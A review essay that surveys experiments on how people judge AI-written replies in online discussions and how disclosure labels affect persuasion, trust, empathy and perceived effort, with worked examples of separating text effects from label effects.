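# How people react to AI-written replies in online discussion, and what disclosure changes

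## Machine replies, disclosure and how reactions are measured

A machine reply is a reply in an online discussion that an AI system generated, whether a person or an automated account posted it. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text, have made such replies fluent and cheap to produce. These replies now appear alongside human ones in comment threads, forums and social feeds. Disclosure means telling readers, through an account name, a tag or a statement, that a machine wrote the text or helped to write it. Readers often get no such notice.

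Researchers disagree about what drives people's reactions. Some think readers judge the words, some that they judge the author, and some that machine replies lower trust in everyone in the thread. They disagree partly because studies measured different things, or compared different pairs of replies, but described their results in the same terms.

### Four kinds of machine reply

Some bots comment unprompted. Comment Robert, an account run by the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo, picks users' posts and replies to them under its own name. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, give the example of a user who hopes to win a concert ticket lottery. The bot replies with a wish that every city on the user's music map be marked "sold out".

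A platform assistant replies only when someone tags it. On X, a user types @grok in a reply, and Grok, xAI's assistant, answers publicly in the same thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 of these exchanges from the spring of 2025. In 79.8% of them, the request came inside an existing thread, and the most common purposes were to get information or to check a claim ("Is this true?"). Another collection, *@GrokSet* (2026), contains 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. The person who tags Grok wants a machine reply, but the person whose claim is being checked and others reading the thread may not.

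An AI agent can also reply from a person's own account. In 2024 Weibo offered its top influencers an agent that answers followers' comments for them, under an "AI Agent" tag. *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?* (Levitt, 2026) reproduces an exchange about carrot juice in which a follower says they like the tomato flavour, and the agent agrees that tomato is great and suggests trying something different next time. This blurs authorship, because the reply comes from the influencer's account but is tagged as AI. Yang Gao, who studied the feature, told Levitt that followers know an AI wrote the reply but "still feel the human touch".

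Finally, a person can post AI-written text as their own without telling anyone, so researchers have to estimate how common this is. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran 995,629 LinkedIn posts through a program that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. They left out everything under 50 words because the program needs longer texts. They studied posts rather than replies, and a typical one-line comment would fall well below the cut-off, so large-scale records provide the least information about this kind of machine reply.

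These cases are easier to tell apart if we distinguish the actual author from the stated author. The actual author is whoever wrote the words. The stated author is whoever readers are led to believe wrote them, whether by an account name, a label or an experimenter's instructions. Comment Robert and Grok are both the actual and stated authors of their replies. When a person pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, the chatbot is the actual author and the person is the stated one. Some governments now regulate such mismatches. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) note in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that, since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system.

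### What people say and what people do

Perception is what readers say about a reply or its author, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had readers rate an author on 27 statements covering trustworthiness, caring, competence, likability and the wish for further contact. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked mostly about the reply and its effect on the reader, with items such as "Reading this response makes me feel validated". They combined some of these items into a score for feeling heard, a person's sense that the replier understood and cared about what they said. Questions about the author and questions about the reply can give different answers, because a reader can think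 well of a message and badly of the person who let a machine write it. An experiment with simulated discussions, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), had participants rate the value of each comment and the politeness of the user who posted it, and asked them directly whether they thought the user was a bot.

Acceptance is what readers do with a reply: answer it, upvote it, change their mind because of it, or choose to receive another. Measures of acceptance can also mislead, although they look like harder evidence. *When Influencers Delegate Replies*, a journal article by Gao and three colleagues, measured acceptance of the Weibo influencers' agent by whether followers went on to comment on the influencer's later posts. Commenting rose more among followers who received an AI reply than among those who did not. But popular influencers cannot answer thousands of comments, so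 the alternative to an AI reply was mostly no reply, and the result does not show how a machine reply compares with a human one.

Reply counts can also overstate how much people talk to each other when AI participants are replying too. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that placed AI participants in human discussions. In human-only discussions, 63% of people who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in discussions with generic AI participants. But people replied to each other less when the generic AI was present, with 0.35 human-to-human replies per participant compared with 0.48 in human-only discussions. AI participants with assigned personas did not have this effect (0.50 per participant).

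A reader can accept a view without upvoting or answering anything, so researchers measure changes of belief by asking for the person's opinion before and after. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for it, and rate it again. Among people who saw no label, support rose by 12.6 points.

People can rate AI replies higher than human ones and still prefer to hear from a human. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between an empathetic reply from a human and one from an AI, and truthfully told them the source each time. In the first three studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose those. The ratings may be biased, because participants rated an AI reply only when they had chosen one, perhaps expecting it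 to do well. Still, a platform that relied only on the ratings would be wrong about which reply its users would choose.

Ratings of single replies also don't capture the mix of feelings people express and expect in a discussion, sometimes called its emotional ecology. A joke that suits a football thread would be out of place among condolences. Chen and colleagues found that Comment Robert's remarks could come across as warm and funny, or as hostile beneath polite wording.

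### Varying the text and the label separately

People who react badly to a labelled machine reply may dislike the writing or the label. A crossed experiment can separate these effects because it varies the actual author and the stated author independently, so some participants see a false label. An ordinary comparison of human and machine replies cannot, because the writing and the label change together.

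Suppose each reader sees one reply and rates its warmth from 1 to 7. A coin toss determines whether a person or a language model wrote the reply, and a second toss determines whether the label above it reads "human" or "AI". The ratings below are invented.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| AI text | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The rating rises by 0.6 down either column, where the words change but the stated author stays the same. This difference is the text effect. The rating falls by 0.5 across either row, where the stated author changes but the words stay the same. This difference is the label effect. A platform that labels everything truthfully shows readers only human text labelled human (5.0) and AI text labelled AI (5.1). These two ratings are nearly equal because the AI text raises the rating by 0.6 and the AI label lowers it by 0.5.

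A researcher with the budget for only two of these cells could reach any of three conclusions:

- With the two honest cells, 5.0 against 5.1, they might conclude that readers don't care whether a machine replies. In fact readers in this example care about the label a good deal, and about the words slightly more.
- With AI text only, under both labels, the result is 5.6 against 5.1. The headline would be that people mark down machine replies. That is true of the label, but the honestly labelled machine reply still does as well as the human one.
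- With everything labelled human, the result is 5.0 against 5.6, and machine replies look clearly better. A platform that acted on this and then introduced truthful labels would lose nearly all of the advantage.

The invented numbers are tidier than real ones in that the AI label lowers the scores of both texts by 0.5. If it lowered the AI text's score by a full point and left the human text's score unchanged, there would be no single label effect to report. Statisticians call this an interaction, and detecting it requires all four cells.

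Many published studies don't test every combination of actual author and stated author. Nakano and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write every text in their study, then told readers that some share of it, from 0% to 100%, came from AI. Ratings of the author generally fell after the disclosure. The study measures the effect of the label in fine steps, but because it included no human-written texts, it can't show how readers' reactions to AI and human writing differ. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI replies with those of trained crisis-line volunteers. On a five-point compassion scale, AI replies scored 0.83 points higher when readers didn't know who had written each reply, and 0.38 points higher when the replies were accurately labelled. Nobody saw a volunteer's reply labelled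 as AI, so we can't tell whether that label would have lowered its score as much as it lowered the scores of the AI replies.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4, each under both human and AI labels. On a five-point quality scale, human advice scored 3.64 when labelled human and 3.52 when labelled AI, while GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 and 3.91. GPT-4's advice therefore scored 0.49 higher than human advice under the human label and 0.39 higher under the AI label. The AI label lowered scores by 0.12 for human advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's. When both were labelled correctly, GPT-4's advice still scored higher, at 3.91 against 3.64.

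The label differences in that experiment were not statistically significant, but there is reason for caution because 288 of the 931 people who started could not correctly recall the authorship information in the instructions. Festor and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. In a second experiment, with the label on every page, the difference was clearer, with advice labelled human scoring 3.91 and advice labelled AI scoring 3.60. The visibility of the label seems to affect the size of the label effect a study finds.

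The near-tie in the invented table also has a real counterpart. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) describes a study in which participants wrote about a situation in their own lives and received a reply. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, people felt equally heard by human and machine when the labels were accurate.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Finding no significant difference is not enough to establish a tie, because a small study will often miss a difference that exists. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the remedy, an equivalence test. Before seeing any data, researchers decide on the smallest effect they would care about in either direction. They then compute a 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. If the whole interval falls between those two bounds,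 they can call the effect negligible.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this test to ask whether telling people that they were talking to an AI changed how much it persuaded them. They set the bounds at 3.7 points either way on the 100-point scale. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is well within these bounds, so the result passed the test. If the interval had run from −6 to 6, they could have concluded very little, even with the same estimate. Passing does not prove that the effect is exactly zero, and bounds of 3.7 points are too wide for someone worried about a one-point shift in opinion across a whole electorate.

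### Who takes part, how often, and with which model

Most of the controlled evidence comes from paid survey participants. Festor and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paid £1.00 for a first experiment that typically took nine minutes. Wenger and colleagues used Prolific for two of their studies and undergraduates earning course credit for the other two. These participants read the reply to the end because the study requires it. Someone scrolling through a thread can see an AI label and move on, and rating scales don't measure that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge a version of this problem. Their participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether a disclosure would have put them off starting.

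Most of these experiments also last a single sitting. A regular forum user might see hundreds of labelled replies in a year, and could become more irritated by them or stop noticing the labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, but they tested only one conversation per person.

Text effects also depend on the model and the prompts used. Ovsyannikova and colleagues took their machine text from the same release of GPT-4 as Festor and colleagues, and Wenger and colleagues used GPT-4o. Both models are several generations old by late 2026, and I expect newer ones to give different numbers. Label effects may shift as well, since they depend on what readers think of AI at the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with AI-written text could be one reason they found a weaker penalty than earlier studies had.

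## The view that people judge a reply by what it says

A fact is equally useful, and an argument equally sound, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. If readers judge replies this way, the text effect should be large and the label effect close to zero. Few researchers defend the view in this simple form. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies of narrower questions, such as whether a labelling law would make AI-written propaganda less effective.

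*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,231 people in Britain and the US read counterarguments on the issue that mattered most to them. They became more open to other views when the counterargument used evidence rather than emotion, and when its tone was respectful. Whether the human arguer belonged to their own party or an opposing one made no significant difference. Whether an AI wrote the reply might also matter little, but this is only an analogy, because people may doubt an AI for different reasons than they doubt a political opponent.

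### Social habits toward computers

People may respond to machines by social habit, which is another reason to expect that labelling a reply as AI-written has a small effect. The idea goes back to the Stanford communication researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves. In experiments described in *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), experienced computer users judged a computer's performance by the rules they use for people, such as giving praise of others more weight than self-praise. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) concluded from a long series of experiments that people respond to media as they respond to other people.

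In one of Nass's experiments, described on the textbook site A First Look, a computer praised some users' problem-solving and criticised others', regardless of how well they had done. The praised users liked the computer more and thought it more helpful. If flattery works on people who know it comes from a machine, telling readers that an AI wrote a reply may not stop them from reacting to it socially.

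But the experiment compared kind and unkind words from a computer, so it measured only the effect of the words. Praise from a person might have worked better still. Habit also explains only some reactions. It could account for someone thanking a bot or taking offence at it, but not for a statistic changing their mind, and most of the labelling experiments have measured changes of mind.

### One message under three labels

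Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, directly tested whether labels make messages less persuasive. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their agreement with one of four policy claims from 0 to 100, then showed them a short message arguing for it. GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. The message in favour of paying college athletes, for example, cited the revenue of college sports, a study of players' market value and a quotation from a former Duke basketball player. The researchers picked topics on which few people hold firm views, because a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message changes people's minds.

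In a 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues, some participants read that a text came from an expert AI model trained in US policy, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and some read nothing about the author. To make the labels hard to miss, the researchers had participants pick a number from one to ten to choose which "expert AI model" or "policy expert" they would hear from, then showed that number above the message.

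The labels worked, in the sense that 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group believed them, or 92.0% of the two groups together. This count is generous, since it includes people who said they had not wondered about the author until the researchers asked. The message moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and it did so about equally under each label:

| Average per group (0–100 scales) | Labelled AI expert | Labelled human expert | No label |
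| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in support for the claim | 9.44 | 10.73 | 9.35 |
| Judged accuracy of the message | 63.49 | 64.75 | 63.86 |
| Intention to share it | 43.93 | 45.66 | 45.61 |

Gallegos and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between groups. After adjusting for topic and starting opinion, they estimated that the AI label shifted people's opinions 1.04 points less than the human label and 0.11 points more than no label.

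The study's design made the content likely to matter more than the label. The researchers asked GPT-4o for expert sources, data and a quotation, and they note that fact-based writing tends to persuade regardless of who wrote it. They expect that labels could carry a larger penalty if models wrote more personal, human-sounding appeals. Both labels also called the source an expert, so a reply tagged only "AI" on a social platform might be less persuasive.

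Gallegos and colleagues argue that the no-label group is the right comparison for a labelling law, because human writing would carry no label under most proposals. I think the human label is often the better comparison for comment threads, where replies come with a name and usually a face, and most readers presumably take the poster for a person unless something suggests otherwise. In the experiment's no-label group, only 39% thought a human had written the message, and 31% already thought it was AI-generated, so an AI label couldn't change much for that 31%.

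### Disclosing a bot in a group discussion

Reading one message in a survey is also very different from taking part in a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) came closer to a real discussion by putting British participants into chatrooms of four or five people. Each group spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had drawn from a survey of 66 experts, and posted one that nobody had raised. Each post opened with "Have you considered" and included a sentence of explanation, but did not ask anyone to respond.

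The main measure was the number of different arguments each participant made, excluding the bot's posts. GPT-4o counted them, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 80% of a sample of 100 comments. The first experiment had 1,786 people and no AI label. The bot appeared as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)", and groups with either version produced an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without a bot.

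Only the second experiment, with 2,611 people, tested disclosure, by adding bots named "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". Groups without a bot averaged 15.4 arguments. Groups with the moderator bot averaged 17.4 when its name didn't mention AI and 16.6 when it did. Groups with the bot as an ordinary participant averaged 16.2 without the AI label and 16.4 with it. The label made no significant difference on the main measure for either the moderator (p = 0.573) or the participant (p = 0.568).

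People sometimes discussed the bot's point as they would anyone else's. In one group, the moderator bot suggested that AI could spot rare symptoms that humans miss. A participant agreed at once and added that AI would have much larger databases, and another asked whether this would put nurses out of work.

In the second experiment, the moderator bot also lowered participants' ratings of how well the discussion had represented their own and other people's views, and the AI label made little difference to this either. The bot lowered the ratings by 0.185 standard deviations without the label and by 0.193 with it. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments did not always fit the exchange under way. If so, people were judging the bot by what it said.

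The topic makes the small label differences a bit more surprising, since readers had an obvious reason to discount an AI's arguments about the merits of AI. But the estimates are imprecise. The labelled moderator raised participants' argument counts by 0.152 standard deviations and the unlabelled one by 0.231. This difference was not significant, but the label could still have removed a third of the benefit, which would matter to a platform.

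### Arguing with people about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test than opinions on college sports. People who hold them become less sure after talking with large language models. In *Just the facts*, Costello and colleagues varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the replies.

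In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts persuade people more or less when they appear to come from a person. They had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another claim that most experts reject, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other claims, with no significant difference between the two groups. A more human-like tone made no significant difference either.

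The "expert" label only weakly implied a human, and not everyone took it that way. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group wrote as if they had talked to a person and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. It favoured a model without the label and tone by more than 500,000 to one. But that model dropped label, tone and all their interactions at once, and the calculation penalises every extra term, so the figure overstates the evidence against an effect of the label alone.

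*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a different result. The 554 participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds, following the same instructions whether they thought it was an AI or a human. The supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make them believable.

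Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and by nearly twice as much under the human label, a gap of 5.88 points (95% interval 2.58 to 9.17). Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening to argue with, but participants rated it less neutral and more threatening.

This is the strongest evidence against the view in its pure form. Its weakness is that Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their human partner was human, but did not filter the AI group this way. The people left in the human group may have been more trusting, and so more likely to change their minds anyway. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the people they removed were similar in age, education and starting belief, but those checks don't cover trustfulness.

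Ballot and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result conflicts with Boissin's. People may have become more negative about AI between the two studies, and they may pay more attention to the source when the subject is their own health. I find the health explanation more convincing, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who published in the same month as Ballot, found that labels had no effect on persuasion about policy. It also fits work by Ji and Zhang, summarised in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They found that an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, and that strong arguments only partly offset this effect.

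In other experiments, people were more receptive to messages against their own position when the stated source was an AI. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) found this in four studies with 2,061 people, reported in *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*. Participants saw the AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a similar pattern among 900 people in short online debates against a person or GPT-4. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward the opponent's side, with 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement. The researchers assigned opponents at random, but they didn't randomly assign what participants believed about them. People may give way more easily when no human is there to see them lose, or they may decide that an opponent who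 argued well must have been a machine. Salvi and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The introduction to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. In the pooled results, AI and human communicators did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was weaker at changing what people intended to do.

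### Fact-checks that readers know came from AI

Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8% of the requests to Grok as attempts to verify something. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three online experiments in which 3,978 people read fact-checks described as human-written or AI-assisted. Reading a fact-check made people better at telling true claims from false ones, including when they knew AI was involved, even if they had no positive attitude to AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew AI was involved.

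The last finding suggests that an AI label might help most with conservatives, but the evidence on politics is inconsistent. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the US and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. Hegemann's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) found that AI fact-checks could work better than more traditional methods at reducing Republicans' engagement with political misinformation. That experiment showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed in September 2025, several years and several generations of AI after the others. It also measured engagement with posts, which is different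 from belief in them.

Still, none of the three found that readers rejected a fact-check because AI had produced it. A fact-check gives readers something to assess, such as a source or a date, and labels seem to do more damage when the content doesn't. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found this skepticism even when the headlines were true or written by humans. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A picture supports a claim only if it shows something that happened, so learning that a machine made it removes the evidence. A reply that makes an unsupported claim is closer to a headline than to a fact-check, so I expect a label to hurt it more.

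### What an unmoved opinion leaves open

The main objection to this view is that someone can accept an argument and still think less of whoever posted it. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants about the policy and the message, but not whether they trusted or liked the author. Nakano and colleagues found that authors lose standing when readers learn that AI wrote their text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-generated article swayed readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning readers beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found something similar with fiction. Among 254 readers, labelling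 a story as AI-written barely changed ratings of its quality, but readers thought a human-labelled story had taken far longer to write.

A defender of the view can accept all of this and still point out that, in these experiments, good replies mostly had their effect whoever wrote them. That defense is enough for a single question about whether a claim is true. It is weaker for a forum, where people decide whom to answer and whether to come back, and a low opinion of the author could matter more than one good point.

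The label may also change minds, but by too little for these studies to detect. Gallegos and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points and acknowledge that it could have missed a smaller one. A rough equivalence test using their published figures gives a 90% interval of about −2.6 to 0.5 points for the AI label against the human label, and about −1.4 to 1.7 against no label. If differences under 3 points are treated as negligible, both comparisons meet that standard. If the threshold is 2 points, only the comparison with no label does.

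The result is also weaker when the analysis leaves out the 86 people who did not believe their label. The AI label then moved people 1.82 points less than the human label, and the 90% interval, from about −3.4 to −0.2, extends beyond the 3-point bounds. This isn't a clean comparison, because the exclusion removes twice as many people from the human-label group as from the AI-label group, and the remaining groups are no longer strictly random. Better evidence for equivalence comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose AI label passed an equivalence test they had planned in advance, though with slightly wider bounds.

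Even if the true average effect were zero, readers might still be reacting to the author, since some may distrust an AI while others find it impartial, and the two reactions could cancel out. Readers' beliefs about a particular machine also matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people warned that a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations under the stronger warning. Gallegos and colleagues checked whether the label's effect varied by party, education, knowledge of the topic, experience with AI or age, and found a difference only for age. Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label, about a third of the message's average effect.

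## The view that people care who wrote the reply

The persuasion experiments tested whether a message changed someone's opinion, but many replies aren't meant to persuade. For example, someone writes in a forum that their father has died, and a stranger replies that they are so sorry. The reply gives the bereaved person no new information, but they value it because somebody read the post and decided to write back. If they then learn that a machine wrote it, they lose most of their reason for valuing it, even though the words are the same.

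On this view, a reply is something one person does for another, as well as a piece of text. Thanks, apologies and sympathy mostly show that the sender noticed, regrets something or cares. If readers respond to this, an AI label should slightly lower their ratings of the words, and lower their ratings of the author or their relationship with the author much more. The label should also lower ratings of replies that a person wrote, since readers can react only to who they think the author is.

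### The feeling-heard experiment

*AI can help people feel heard*, one of the clearest tests of this view, is the source of the near-tie mentioned earlier between honestly labelled human and machine replies. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California recruited 540 people on Prolific and had them describe aloud a complicated situation they were dealing with. One participant was torn about sending a son to live with his father, and another about whether to repair or replace a truck. The researchers dropped 39 people whose descriptions were too thin.

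*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyzes the experiment's public data, describes the rest of the design. For about half of the participants, another recruit read the transcript and wrote a reply meant to make the person feel understood. For the others, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply of similar length. In total, 456 people returned to read their reply, which the researchers attributed, sometimes falsely, to a person or to Bing Chat.

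Participants then rated the reply and the responder on seven-point scales:

| What participants rated | Effect of AI text instead of human text | Effect of AI label instead of human label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| How heard they felt | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| How well the responder understood them | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| How connected they felt to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

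The text effect is about the same size in every row. The label effect is nearly three times as large for connection with the responder as for accuracy of the reply, which is what we would expect if the label mainly changes how people see the author.

An AI label also made people feel less heard by about the same amount whether Bing or a human had written the text. The drop was 0.52 standard deviations for Bing's text and 0.51 for text written by people.

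When replies were labelled honestly, the benefit of Bing's better wording and the penalty for its AI label almost cancelled out. Participants felt 0.08 standard deviations less heard by Bing than by a person (p = 0.56), but the 95% interval runs from 0.34 below to 0.20 above, so there could still be a difference in either direction. Bing's honestly labelled reply scored slightly higher on accuracy (0.26 standard deviations, p = 0.051) and slightly lower on connection (0.17, p = 0.18).

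Bing's advantage seems to have come from the kind of support it offered. In a follow-up study, its replies scored higher than the human ones for emotional support (5.76 against 4.64) but lower for practical support (3.28 against 4.31). Bing also estimated participants' sadness and fear more accurately than the human responders did, but not their anger. The human responders were strangers doing a paid task, though, so a friend or a regular in a forum for parents might well have done better.

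### Later experiments on the label

In Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues used only AI-generated messages and varied the label. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. Because the result recurred across so many studies, it is strong evidence for a label effect.

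Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which participants also estimated how much AI had edited the replies labelled as human. The more editing they suspected, the less empathic they found the reply, despite its label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, finds the same opposing effects across the recent literature. People rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate any wording as less empathic when they think AI produced it.

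Participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study preferred the AI replies even when the labels were accurate, which is the finding that fits this view least well. But they were reading replies to someone else's experience, whereas Yin's participants were reading a reply to their own trouble and could wonder whether anyone had cared about it. In a public thread, the label may therefore matter more to the person who posted than to everyone else reading.

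### Disclosure across six kinds of writing

The label's effect should also depend on the text's purpose. Nakano and colleagues tested this with 261 participants from a Japanese crowdworking site and 18 texts covering six communicative acts: persuading, interacting, reflecting, describing, exploring ideas and imagining. The persuasive texts included a comment on a news article and an apology. The interacting texts were an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital.

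Each participant read four texts and rated each text's author before and after learning what share of the text AI had supposedly written. The researchers also showed this share by highlighting sentences. They analysed 990 paired evaluations.

The larger the stated AI share, the further the author's ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Ratings of warmth fell most for letters. On seven-point scales, trustworthiness fell about a third of a point more for letters than for descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry, and caring and likability fell about half a point more. Competence fell less for letters than for descriptive texts. Nakano and colleagues say that AI use "boosted perceived competence" in letters, but their estimates imply that it still fell.

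Participants also explained their ratings, in 929 usable comments. Of these, 532 gave reasons for a lower opinion and 397 gave reasons for a higher or unchanged one. The reasons for a lower opinion varied with the kind of writing:

| Reason for a lower opinion of the author | Letters | Descriptive texts | All six kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts about credibility or expertise | 7 | 39 | 144 |
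| Awkward or mechanical style | 21 | 22 | 132 |
| Lack of effort | 10 | 11 | 103 |
| Wrong occasion for AI | 29 | 4 | 82 |
| Lost human touch and sincerity | 22 | 7 | 71 |

Readers of the descriptive texts mostly doubted whether the author knew the subject or had checked the AI's facts. Readers of the letters mostly thought AI didn't belong in them. The complaints about style are odd because these readers had read and rated the same text before they heard about AI. Disclosure seems to have changed how the sentences sounded to them.

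The design probably exaggerates the drop. Participants first thought a person had written the text, then learned otherwise and answered the same questions again, which invites a change of answer. This is more like discovering a deception than reading a reply labeled from the start. Some readers also rated the author as more sincere and capable after the researchers said that AI had written none of the text. They were among those who, in 58 comments, welcomed the news or said it left their opinion unchanged.

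### Effort

People often judge work by how much effort they think went into it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. In the fiction experiment by Todasco and Cesare, Claude wrote every story, but readers' typical guess at the writing time was 148 minutes when the story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", 75 minutes when it had no author line, and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude.

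Readers who guessed that the story took longer to write also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew that an AI wrote it (a correlation of 0.37). Perhaps a sense of effort adds to enjoyment, or perhaps people who like a story assume that someone worked hard on it. If readers mostly valued effort, a 23-fold difference in estimated time should have lowered the ratings a good deal, but they averaged 4.72 out of 7 under the human label, 4.52 under the AI label and 4.37 with no author line. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the study was too small to detect a slight penalty.

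Time spent on a reply is time spent on its recipient, whereas a short story is not addressed to anyone in particular, so effort may matter more in a conversation than it did here. Effort already matters when people judge authors. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought that the creators of labelled texts were less qualified and had made less effort. In the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, 77 of the 103 comments about lack of effort were about texts with a stated AI share of at least 50%. One reader wrote that using AI "gives the impression of just being lazy".

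### Mind and feeling

When the chatbot Comment Robert answers a post under its own name, no person has avoided the work of replying, so laziness cannot easily explain a bad reaction. Readers may instead object because they think there is no feeling behind the words. "I'm sorry" ordinarily reports a feeling, and most people doubt that a chatbot has any.

Yin and colleagues had participants rate Bing's ability to feel things such as pain and joy and its ability to think and plan. The AI label's effect on people's sense of connection depended on both ratings, but its effects on feeling heard and on the reply's accuracy did not reliably depend on either. People's beliefs about an AI's mind therefore seem to matter more for how connected they feel than for how they judge its reply.

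*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (Shen, DiPaola and colleagues, 2024) measured people's empathy for AI narrators. In June 2023, 985 people wrote a personal story, read one story by a person and one by ChatGPT, and rated their empathy for each narrator. When ChatGPT had written its story in response to the participant's own, empathy for its narrator averaged 4.30 without a label and 4.02 when participants knew the source. For AI stories chosen from a set written earlier, it fell from 3.83 to about 3.6. Participants weren't randomly assigned to know the source or not, since these comparisons are between separate studies, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old.

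The ChatGPT stories also described illnesses and recoveries that had never happened, so readers may have withdrawn their empathy because the stories were invented rather than because their author could not feel. The same ambiguity would arise if a bot in a support forum claimed to have been through a divorce.

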